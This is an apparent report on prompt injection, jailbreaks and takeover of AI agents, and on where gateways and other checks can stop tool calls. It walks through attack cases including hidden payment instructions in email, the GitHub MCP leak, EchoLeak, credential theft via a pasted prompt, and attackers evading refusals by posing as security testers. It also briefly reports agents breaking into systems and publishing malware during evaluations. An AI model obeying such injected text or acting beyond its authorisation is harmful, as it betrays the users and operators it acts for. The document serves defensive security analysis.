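# Jailbroken and manipulated AI agents, and whether a gateway can keep the attacker away from the checks

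## Agents, tool calls and the places where a check can sit

An AI agent is a language model inside a software loop. The model produces only text, but some of that text takes the form of a *tool call*, a structured request to do something such as read a file, send an email or pay a bill. The software carries out these requests. Examples in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) include a support chatbot that can issue refunds, a voice bot that transfers money in response to a phone call, and a coding assistant that can run commands on its user's machine.

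The security problem arises because agents act on emails, web pages and documents whose authors they cannot verify. A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to do something its developer or operator has forbidden. In *prompt injection*, an attacker's instructions reach the model as part of its input. The injection is direct if the instructions come through the user's message and indirect if they come through content the agent reads. A *takeover* occurs when an attacker's instructions determine which tool calls the agent requests.

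One response is to put a *gateway* between the agent and its tools. A gateway is a service that allows or refuses each tool call sent through it, following a set of written rules called its *policy*. How much this helps depends on where in the system the decision is made, so this section describes the system first.

### The agent loop

The running example is an invented company whose accounts department uses an agent to read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. The agent has four tools: `read_email`, `lookup_supplier`, `pay_invoice(payee, amount)` and `send_email`. An employee asks it to pay the invoices that arrived this morning.

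What happens next follows a cycle that the developer of the Claude models sets out in Anthropic's *How tool use works*:

1. The agent program (the software around the model) sends the model the employee's message and a list of the tools, with the arguments each one takes.
2. The model returns a tool call, here `read_email`, and a code that marks the reply as a request for a tool.
3. The program carries out the call and fetches the email.
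4. The program sends the model a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's reply and the text of the email.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model returns a reply without a tool call.

On later passes the accounts agent would look up the supplier, pay the invoice and perhaps email a confirmation.

Step 2 doesn't touch the company's bank account, because the model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own". Between steps 2 and 3, the program holds a complete request that nobody has acted on yet. This gap is a natural *control point*, a place where a check can allow or refuse the action. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) observe in *AEGIS* that most current software executes the tool call with little or no check in between. Logging tools may record the call, but that doesn't recover money already sent.

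Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and a sandbox for running code, on its own servers. The work is usually complete before the customer's program receives anything, so the customer usually can't check those calls in its own software before they run.

### One stream of text

The program sends the conversation to the model again on each pass because the model doesn't retain it. In *Basic Agentic Loop with Claude and Tool Calling*, a tutorial from the workflow software maker Temporal, every call to the model includes the user's first input, all the earlier replies and all the tool outputs so far.

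Developers write this history as separate messages. The *system prompt* holds the operator's standing instructions ("pay only suppliers on the register"), the user's message holds the task, and tool results hold whatever the agent has fetched. The model receives them as one sequence. Each model has a chat template, a formatting rule that joins the messages and marks the boundaries between them. The appendix of *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints two such templates. In one, the system text, the user's message and the opening of the model's reply follow one another, each after a marker that names its role. Some templates have no slot for a system message. The developer then puts the system text in front of the user's, as *PORTS* (2026) describes, and no marker separates the operator's rules from the request.

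The markers matter because developers train models to give the system message priority. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes that message as a governing layer that should hold even when a later user message conflicts with it. But training only gives the model a tendency to follow this priority. A database can take commands and data through separate channels, so that the data is never run as a command. A language model receives both through one channel, and how it ranks them depends on what it learned.

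Retrieved content is hard to place in that ranking. In a worked example from Anthropic, the model asks for the user's location, and the program looks it up and returns the answer under the "user" role. When an agent retrieves a stranger's email this way, the text arrives in the same kind of message as the employee's own request, although a label identifying it as a tool result can help the model tell them apart.

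Now suppose that an attacker has got into a supplier's mailbox. One of this morning's emails contains an ordinary invoice and also, where a human reader would not notice them, instructions to pay a new account. If the model follows them, it produces something like this:

`{"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments": {"payee": "<new account>", "amount": 4800}}`

The call is well formed. It has a payee and an amount, as every legitimate payment call does, but no field records whether the employee or the email prompted it.

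### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and tools (Model Context Protocol, *Specification*, 2025). The application that contains the model, called the *host*, starts one client for each tool server. The server supplies a list of its tools, the model picks one, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool. MCP's main software libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its maintainers' July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads don't measure the number of working agents, but the format is plainly common.

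MCP standardises how a tool call is requested but, as Microsoft complained in a post current as of April 2026, it has no built-in point for checking policy before the call executes. The July version mostly leaves this unchanged. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, and recommends but does not require that a human be able to deny a call. These duties fall to whoever builds the host and the server. According to the 2025 text, the protocol could not enforce its own security principles, and a system whose builders neglect these duties can still exchange valid messages.

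One change in July helps gateways by requiring HTTP requests to carry the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it without parsing the rest of the message. The name alone is not enough for the accounts agent, because a payment to a supplier of ten years and a payment to the attacker both use `pay_invoice`. A server can mark other arguments to be copied into headers, possibly including the payee. If the payee isn't copied, the gateway has to read the message body to find it.

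### Deciding and enforcing

Stopping the fraudulent payment takes two steps, deciding that it may not go ahead and then blocking it. In a small program the same few lines of code do both, but in a gateway separate components often do each step.

The gateway that Kodathala built returns "allow" or "deny" before a tool call runs, and by default it leaves the agent program to execute the call. It returns a denial as a protocol error so that the program cannot treat it as a result. Yuan and colleagues insert code into the agent program. This code catches each tool call, sends the name and arguments to the gateway, and suspends the agent until the gateway returns a verdict of allow, block or pending. A pending call waits for a human reviewer, and the inserted code checks for the reviewer's decision every two seconds for up to five minutes.

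In both arrangements a refusal takes effect only if the agent program complies with it, so Yuan and colleagues make no claims about calls that the agent issues outside the code they have instrumented. Kodathala offers an optional mode that relies less on the agent program's compliance. In this mode the gateway forwards permitted calls itself and releases the necessary credentials only after approving a call. In the accounts department that would mean keeping the bank credentials away from the agent, because an agent program with its own copy could make payments that the gateway had refused.

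The split also affects what a log can prove. A "deny" in the gateway's records shows that the gateway refused the payment, but not that the payment was stopped. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) treat such records as claims in *guardscope*, a framework for measuring which actions a control actually checks. They accept a refusal as effective only when a separate sensor in the operating system confirms that the action left no trace.

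### Five places for a check

The easiest place to put a check is the system prompt, because it requires no other software. The company writes there that the agent must never pay an account missing from the register. The model then decides whether to make a payment by weighing that rule against everything else in its input, and enforces the rule by not producing the call. Microsoft tested agents with rules of this kind on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reports a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The test was internal and the post that reports it introduces Microsoft's own gateway toolkit, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a rate that far from zero is hard to dismiss when each violation might be a payment.

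A second model can review what the first one proposes. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), a separate model judges whether the user's intent and the circumstances support an action that changes something. This suits the accounts agent rather well, because "the employee asked for this morning's invoices and this payment isn't one of them" is difficult to write as a fixed rule. However, the reviewer is also a model reading text, and an attacker may have written some of that text. The reviewer also needs something to enforce its verdict. MAS-Guard typically attaches to hooks in the agent's own software, so the agent program enforces what the second model decides.

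The agent program can also do the checking itself. Anthropic advises developers who want human approval or conditional execution to write the loop by hand, which lets them put their own code between the tool call and its execution. Frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, provide hooks for this, but *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that they include no safety rules. A check here has access to the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the session. Kodathala objects that a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised too. That holds if the attacker controls the process and not just the model's output. A coding agent that can run shell commands may well be able to alter the program around it, but the accounts agent, with its four narrow tools, has no obvious way to do so.

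A gateway moves the decision into a separate service. It receives the full tool call, so it can compare the payee with the supplier register without relying on the agent program's account of what is permitted. The idea comes from the reference monitor of older computer security, a mechanism that checks every access and that nobody outside can tamper with, though a gateway can check only the calls that reach it.

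The operating system and the network sit below all of these. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every file a program opens and every connection it makes, and a network filter can block all outgoing traffic except to approved addresses. Neither depends on the agent using the proper route, but both have much less information to work with. Toyoda and colleagues describe a check in the kernel as working with file paths, network addresses and process histories, with no record of which tool the agent called or in which session. An honest payment and a fraudulent one would both appear there as a connection to the same bank.

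Toyoda and colleagues quantify this trade-off by listing 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect and working out which of them each placement checks regardless of how the deployment is set up. A gateway that handles only web-based tool calls checks one path. If it also carries calls to tools on the local machine, it checks three. The agent program's own permission system checks five, and the kernel checks 13. Most of these results come from analysis of the designs, since the experiments tested only four of the 15 paths. The counts also don't measure danger, because that depends on which paths an agent can use. If the accounts agent can affect the world only through its four tools, and calls to all four go through the gateway, there may be only one path to guard. If the same agent also has a shell, the other 14 start to matter.

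Many operators put checks in more than one of the five places. The attacker who wrote the supplier's email needs the agent to request the payment and the request to go through. The hidden instructions may be enough to make the agent request it. Does an attacker who controls which actions an agent requests also control whether anything stops those actions?

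## How an adversary takes over an agent

How much an attacker can do to an agent depends partly on who the attacker is. An employee using the agent, a fraudster who emails that employee and a stranger whose web page the agent opens can each get the model to read their text. But a safeguard that works against the stranger may be useless against the employee.

### Who the adversary is

Suppose a customer jailbreaks a support chatbot and gets it to refund an order that doesn't qualify. The customer has no power to issue refunds, but the company gave the chatbot that power, so the customer is abusing the company's authority.

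In an injection, the adversary is an outsider and usually abuses the user's authority. The accounts agent, for example, can pay invoices because it acts for an employee who is allowed to pay them.

| | Who writes the instructions | How they reach the model | Whose authority the adversary abuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's message | The operator's |
| Direct injection | Someone who deceives the user | The user's message | The user's |
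| Indirect injection | A third party | An email, web page or other content the agent reads | The user's, and often the operator's |

Other writers define these terms differently. In an April 2026 study of injections on the public web, Google uses "direct injection" to mean a user jailbreaking a chatbot. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, defines prompt injection more broadly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Its definition covers any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, so every jailbreak is a prompt injection. The narrower definitions are more useful for choosing a safeguard. Asking the user to confirm a payment may stop an injection, because the user is the victim, but it won't stop a jailbreak.

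### When the adversary runs the agent

The company behind the support chatbot decides what stands between the chatbot and the payment system, and a customer who jailbreaks the chatbot has no say in it. That changes when the adversary also sets up the agent, as in the case described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The attackers, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They connected it to their own MCP servers so it could execute commands on remote machines, operate a browser and test systems for weaknesses. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

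Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got around the training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were doing defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. Anthropic estimates that the model then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it took between one and four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a human took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the next step. The model sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

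A check could have been placed between this agent's model and its tools, as in any agent, but the attackers owned the agent. Their own people approved the move to active exploitation and the choice of data to steal. The victims could rely only on the defences of their own networks. Anthropic could ban the accounts because the model ran as its service, and it did so over about ten days. A group running a downloadable model on its own hardware wouldn't face even that obstacle. GTG-1002 doesn't look like a one-off, since the malware catalogue Malpedia lists more than 30 further designations of the same kind under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

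A gateway can therefore defend an agent only if the agent's operator wants it there. This is true of many agents, including the one in the accounts department.

### A user who passes the message on

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a direct injection carried out as a controlled exercise in February 2026. A researcher playing the attacker sent an Anthropic employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and asked the employee to run an attached, ready-to-paste prompt. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one of its setup steps told Claude Code to read the file containing the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Across 25 repeats of the prompt, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

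The figure of 24 out of 25 measures the model's response to one well-made prompt, not how many employees would fall for the email, since the exercise reports on only one employee. Anthropic says the figure was high because the model's defences use the user's intent as their reference point, and here the instruction came from the user, so nothing looked out of place. The company adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. That may be a little generous, because a careful contractor could have asked why a setup step needed to send credentials to a stranger.

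By the definitions above, this is a direct injection, not a jailbreak, because the employee wasn't trying to get anything forbidden. The case is harder if the employee pastes in a supplier's email that contains hidden instructions and asks for a summary. The injection is still direct because the text arrives in the user's message, but the user never meant those words as a request. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that defences that label each piece of input by its source nearly all label the user's own message as trusted. If someone tricks the user into pasting a stranger's text, that label is wrong from the start.

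After Anthropic's exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt could then act as an indirect injection against an agent whose user had never seen the email. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if any agent picked it up.

Group chats also blur the line between direct and indirect injection. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent they gave real email, chat and file access and a small cryptocurrency wallet. In some attacks, an unverified member of a WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack group mentioned the agent and asked for something harmful, such as a transfer of funds. Software can pass such a message to the model in the role meant for instructions, so that it looks like a request from the agent's owner. Zhao and colleagues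 still count it as indirect injection because the owner never gave the sender any authority.

Group-chat attacks reportedly succeeded uniformly across the five models tested. They were only 15 of the 169 attacks in the set, but they account for most of the successes against the most resistant model. Attacks on that model succeeded 10.7% of the time, or 18 times, so if all 15 group-chat attacks worked, only three of the other 154 did. The model was fairly good at ignoring instructions inside documents and emails, but not instructions that seemed to come from someone entitled to give them.

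An attacker can also imitate the user without writing any instructions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real, so another extension in the same browser could forge a click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. No text from the attacker reached the model, so this is neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection. The attacker still chose what the agent did, so a definition of takeover limited to written instructions would wrongly exclude this attack.

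### Why the model follows a stranger's instructions

The model receives a supplier's email and the employee's request in one sequence of text. Narisetty and colleagues describe this as an old kind of flaw, in which one channel carries both control and data. Telephone networks once sent their control tones down the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could forge the tones.

The closest relative is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a web page asks for a supplier's name and its software pastes the answer into a query:

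`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = '...'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If a visitor types a name that contains a quotation mark, the database's parser takes that mark as the end of the name and reads whatever follows as part of the command, so the visitor can write commands for the database.

For years developers tried to recognise malicious input and filter it out. The parameterised query solved the problem. The software first sends the query with a placeholder for the supplier's name, and supplies the name only after the parser has worked out the structure of the command. The visitor can still type quotation marks and SQL keywords, but the database treats them as part of the name because the command is already fixed.

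This fix is possible because SQL's grammar determines whether each character belongs to a command or a value. English has no such rule, so a model has to infer the difference from context. "Please pay within 14 days" is an instruction when the employee types it, but standard wording when it appears on an invoice. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others, who found that current models don't separate instructions from data well enough to be useful in practice, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes them do so.

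A second difference would remain even with better separation. A database doesn't need to let a supplier's name affect which command it runs, but the accounts agent has to let the email affect what it does, because the payee and the amount are in the email. An invoice with a false account number contains no instruction, so an agent that obeyed only its employer might still pay it.

One could object that human clerks have no grammar for this either, yet they don't usually empty the company's account because someone tells them to in a letter. Models may become as good as clerks, or better. Narisetty and colleagues accept that some defences inside the model keep ordinary attacks to a low success rate, and claim only that none of them can offer a guarantee. How much that matters depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. An attacker who loses nothing can send thousands of emails,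 and a model that refuses nearly all of them may still make the payment. Gavish (2026), writing from inside a company that has to defend such a product, concludes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't a problem engineers can solve once and then leave.

### The confused deputy

An injected instruction can do damage because the agent has permissions that the attacker lacks. Norm Hardy described this pattern long before language models, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

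His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It ran on a machine that many customers shared, and it had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

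The compiler was a deputy for two parties, with permissions from the system and requests from the customer. It had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given file, so the customer could attack the billing records without breaking into anything. One remedy is a *capability*, which Narisetty and colleagues define as an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. If the customer had needed to supply a token for the output file, the attack would have failed, because he had no token for the billing records.

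A language-model agent is a deputy that an attacker can control more fully than Hardy's customer could control the compiler. The customer could choose only a file name, but someone who injects instructions into an agent can choose the action, its target and the order of the steps.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an attacker can take over an agent through GitHub, a website where developers store code. A user may own both public and private repositories, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. The researchers posted an issue with a hidden malicious purpose on their own public repository. Then, acting as the owner, they asked an agent, Claude 4 Opus connected to GitHub through MCP, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched data from the owner's private repositories and published it in the public one. The leaked data included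 the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and his salary.

The attacker in this demonstration could post an issue but couldn't read the private repositories, while the agent could do both. GitHub's permission system worked as designed, since every call came with the owner's valid credentials, and Invariant Labs stresses that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by changing its server. Anthropic similarly notes that anyone investigating such a leak afterwards would see only a successful, authorised call in the log.

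By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, though Invariant Labs says many users choose to allow everything. Invariant Labs sells tools for detecting such attacks and used demonstration repositories, so the result shows that an attack can work when no component is faulty, but not how often this happens.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial assistant that can draw on a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider without an account could extract company data by sending one crafted email. Nobody in the company had to click on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and several other protections. The data left through an image that loaded automatically, so there was no payment or outgoing email for a user to question.

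The Aim Labs researchers who found the flaw told Microsoft in January 2025, and the company finished its patch that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that, according to Microsoft, no attacker had obtained sensitive user data. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of what an attacker could have done to a live product, but no actual theft is known.

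Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, counts EchoLeak as a case of the "lethal trifecta", his term for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The GitHub agent also had all three. Removing any one of them stops that kind of theft, but it wouldn't protect the accounts department, because an attacker who wants a payment doesn't need the agent to reveal anything.

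### Tools, memory and other agents

Attackers can use anything the agent program adds to the model's input, including the list of tools, not just the email from a hijacked mailbox. Whoever runs a tool server writes the descriptions of its tools, so a malicious operator can put instructions in them. The model reads the descriptions when it decides which tool to use, so those instructions can influence it even if it never calls the tool. Invariant Labs calls this tool poisoning and distinguishes it from the GitHub leak, in which all the tools were trustworthy and only the data was malicious.

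A company can partly protect itself by inspecting a tool before approving it. If the tool runs on the company's own machines, staff can read the code and keep the version they checked. They can't control which version runs on someone else's server. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted there can change its behaviour at any time after approval, so the tool in use may differ from the one the company approved. Even a tool that never changes can return hostile content. For example, the connection to GitHub may pass every malware check and still deliver a file containing hostile instructions.

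Memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it began. Many agents store notes, project instructions or the state of long-running tasks, and reload them each time they start. For example, a fraudulent email might get an accounts agent to record that a supplier has changed banks. A month later, the agent could pay the wrong account even if every email that month is genuine, so searching that month's inbox wouldn't reveal the cause. Deleting the original email wouldn't remove the false record. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more of their state between sessions.

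Systems with several agents give an attacker another route. A developer may have a secondary agent read untrusted documents and return only a few structured facts, so that the main agent never sees the raw text. This can be a good defence, but the main agent may trust the report more than it would trust a web page, because the report comes from inside the system. If an injection has taken over the secondary agent, the main agent may then trust the attacker's words more than if it had read them directly.

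Some attacks take over the software around the model without manipulating the model itself. Anthropic learned of three such vulnerabilities in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, a developer downloads a stranger's repository to review it, and a settings file inside makes Claude Code run the stranger's commands at startup, before asking whether the developer trusts the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making the program wait for the developer's answer. An attacker who takes over this software can also reach any checks inside the agent's process.

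Criminals have used similar footholds on a large scale. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, a summary of an OWASP review of 2026 incidents, describes two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages, and OpenAI confirmed that the malware had reached two employees' devices and stolen some credential material. The malware exploited development infrastructure and the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which gave it chances to keep running on a machine.

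OWASP has gathered these routes into a list of ten risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present it with an incident for most entries:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Incident cited |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
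| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its intended scope | – |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP leak |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Natural-language input leads to code that the attacker chose | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted content changes the agent's later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
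| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | – |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated processes | – |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | – |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent acts on its own or conceals what it does | Replit |

The categories overlap. The list puts the GitHub leak under poisoned components, but the researchers who found it insist that no component was compromised. "Goal hijack" would better describe how the attack works.

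The last entry doesn't require an attacker. Anthropic sorts the risks to its own agents into misuse by users, attacks from outside and misbehaviour by the model. Two of the three main incidents in the SC Media summary belong in the last category. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. In the other, a Claude model under evaluation published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. These weren't takeovers, because no adversary was directing the agents. A check on actions may still catch such behaviour, since an unauthorised payment breaks the same rule whether an attacker or the model initiated it.

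### From demonstrations to attacks

Researchers created most of the injections described so far. It is harder to establish what criminals are doing, and Google's April 2026 study is one of the few attempts to find out. Google's researchers first searched Common Crawl, an archive of the public web that collects two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of known injections. Most of the hits were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases, so the team had a Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage and then reviewed the results by hand.

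Many of the remaining injections were mild. Some site owners had left prank instructions for visiting agents to change their tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include extra context or recommend their business. A few tried to trap agents on a page that never finishes loading. The malicious injections were meant to steal data or delete files on a user's machine, and most were crude. Google found few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

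Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It reported only the relative increase, so the starting number may have been small. Its search also missed most social media and any injection with unfamiliar wording, and it didn't cover private channels such as email, which is how EchoLeak would have arrived.

The security firm Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week, and they bear more directly on payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes one web page that spelled out a complete PayPal transaction for any agent able to make payments, and another that tried to steer agents towards a donation link. Several sites shared the same templates, which suggested to Forcepoint that whoever wrote them was using common tools, though neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.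 The injections are not evidence that any agent actually paid.

Later signs point to more serious use. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP's yearly review of agent security, which listed plausible threats in 2025, now lists documented vulnerabilities and breaches. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) said in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. That month, practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's separate list of risks for language-model applications, as they had in the two previous editions, even though recorded incidents remain limited.

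A low count may reflect how little most agents could do until recently. Google's researchers say attacks were hard to justify because hijacked systems often failed to carry out the attacker's wishes reliably. They expect that to change as agents become more capable. Forcepoint says the danger depends on the agent's privileges. A browser assistant that can send email, run commands or make payments is a far more useful target than one that can only summarise pages.

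## Checks that can be talked round: the model, a second model and the user

A company that lets an agent pay invoices has several cheap ways to guard against a fraudulent payment. It can write rules for the model, choose a model whose developer trained it to resist prompt injection, screen incoming emails, have a second model review each payment, or ask the employee to approve it. Each of these checks relies on a model or a person judging text that the attacker may have partly written, so the attacker can try to influence the check as well as the agent.

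How often this works depends on the check, the model and the number of tries. Developers now publish success rates for many of these attacks, usually in a *system card*, the document that describes a new model's safety tests.

### Rules and training

Rules in the system prompt are easy to add. They worked badly in Microsoft's internal test, where agents broke policy on about a quarter of the prompts, but a public challenge in 2026 went much better. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his test copy of OpenClaw, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and extract a secret from it. Under the assistant's rules, nothing in an email could justify revealing credentials, editing its own files, running commands or sending data to outside addresses. Nobody obtained the secret in 6,000 attempts.

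The result covers one assistant with one secret. If the 6,000 attempts were independent, a true success rate of one in 2,000 would still have produced no leak about 5% of the time. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the model's training. Still, 6,000 failures are hard to explain if such rules and training do nothing.

Absolute rules suited the challenge because there was never a good reason for the assistant to reveal its secret. But the accounts agent has to make payments in response to emails, so its rules must separate good reasons for paying from bad ones, and an attacker can try to supply a reason that looks good.

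The training that gives the operator's rules priority over the user's request also covers outside text. In the resulting *instruction hierarchy*, an email or a web page should carry no authority. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning for this, a method that rewards a model for desirable outputs. It plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them, even when they look urgent or official. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red and trains its other GPT models to withstand the attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. The second requirement matters because a model that ignored emails altogether would resist every injection in them but could not pay invoices that arrive by email.

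Older models did poorly at this. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with such a hierarchy, let through 68% and 75% of existing attacks on two benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest flagship, withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones in tests with GPT-Red. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood 96.23% of indirect attacks, so the failure rate for these fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18.

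Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the attacker, since OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training. A test by Gray Swan, an outside firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, is less open to this objection. Gray Swan tried 1,810 indirect injections on both models and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. These results still come from test environments, so they don't give the probability of a breach in a working product. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same point about OpenAI's earlier figures.

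A model can get better at resisting injected instructions without getting better at refusing malicious requests from its own user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test the company reports. But it refused malicious requests in coding and computer use at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated, when tested without the safeguards the company applies in production. The smaller Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). A company worried about customers jailbreaking its support chatbot would learn little from an injection score.

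### Marking and screening outside text

A developer can make the ranking easier for the model by marking text that comes from outside. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a set of Microsoft defences that includes this technique, called *spotlighting*. Before an email reaches the model, the agent program changes how the text looks, for example by putting a special character between all the words. The developer explains in the system prompt that text in this form is material to work on and contains no instructions to follow.

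Unlike a parameterised query, this offers no guarantee. The model can still follow a marked sentence, and spotlighting only makes that less likely.

A *classifier* is a model trained to sort text into categories, here "probably an attack" and "probably harmless". An input classifier reads an email, web page or user message before the agent acts on it, and an output classifier reads the agent's reply or proposed tool call. Each typically produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the software blocks the text or warns the model. Anthropic uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content that enters its browser assistant's input, including manipulated images and deceptive buttons.

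Anthropic's tests of that assistant, Claude for Chrome, show how much depends on the particular classifier. The company used an automated attacker that combined known injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The percentages are shares of all attacks:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
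| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The improvement covers both the classifiers and what the assistant does after a warning. The attacker drew on techniques already known to be effective, so the result is weaker evidence about new ones. Anthropic also finds that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

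Classifiers also raise false alarms. Suppose the accounts department receives 1,000 emails a week, one of them hostile, and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of genuine emails. Staff will have about ten false alarms to examine for each real attack. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more attacks through. Anthropic faces this trade-off with jailbreaks for cyberattacks. For Opus 5.5 it temporarily chose a wider safety margin while it works on its classifiers' false positives. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to the older Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Some legitimate users therefore get a weaker model because of the extra caution.

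Good results on a standard benchmark can also mislead. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector called Attention Tracker that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. On another benchmark it missed 69% of attacks, and a simple change to the attack raised that to 100%. They also cite Nasr and others (2025), who used adaptive attacks to defeat most of twelve published defences, including spotlighting, over 90% of the time.

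### A second model as judge

A classifier typically looks for signs of an attack. A second model that reviews the agent's actions, as in MAS-Guard, can also consider what the user asked for. Because the reviewing model didn't plan the work, a mistake in the agent's reasoning won't necessarily affect its review.

OpenAI builds such a judge into Codex, its coding agent, and calls it Auto-review. Codex can run commands inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the machine. Before it can run certain commands outside the sandbox, a second model evaluates them. If that model finds a command unsafe, Auto-review blocks it and tells the agent not to attempt anything substantially similar.

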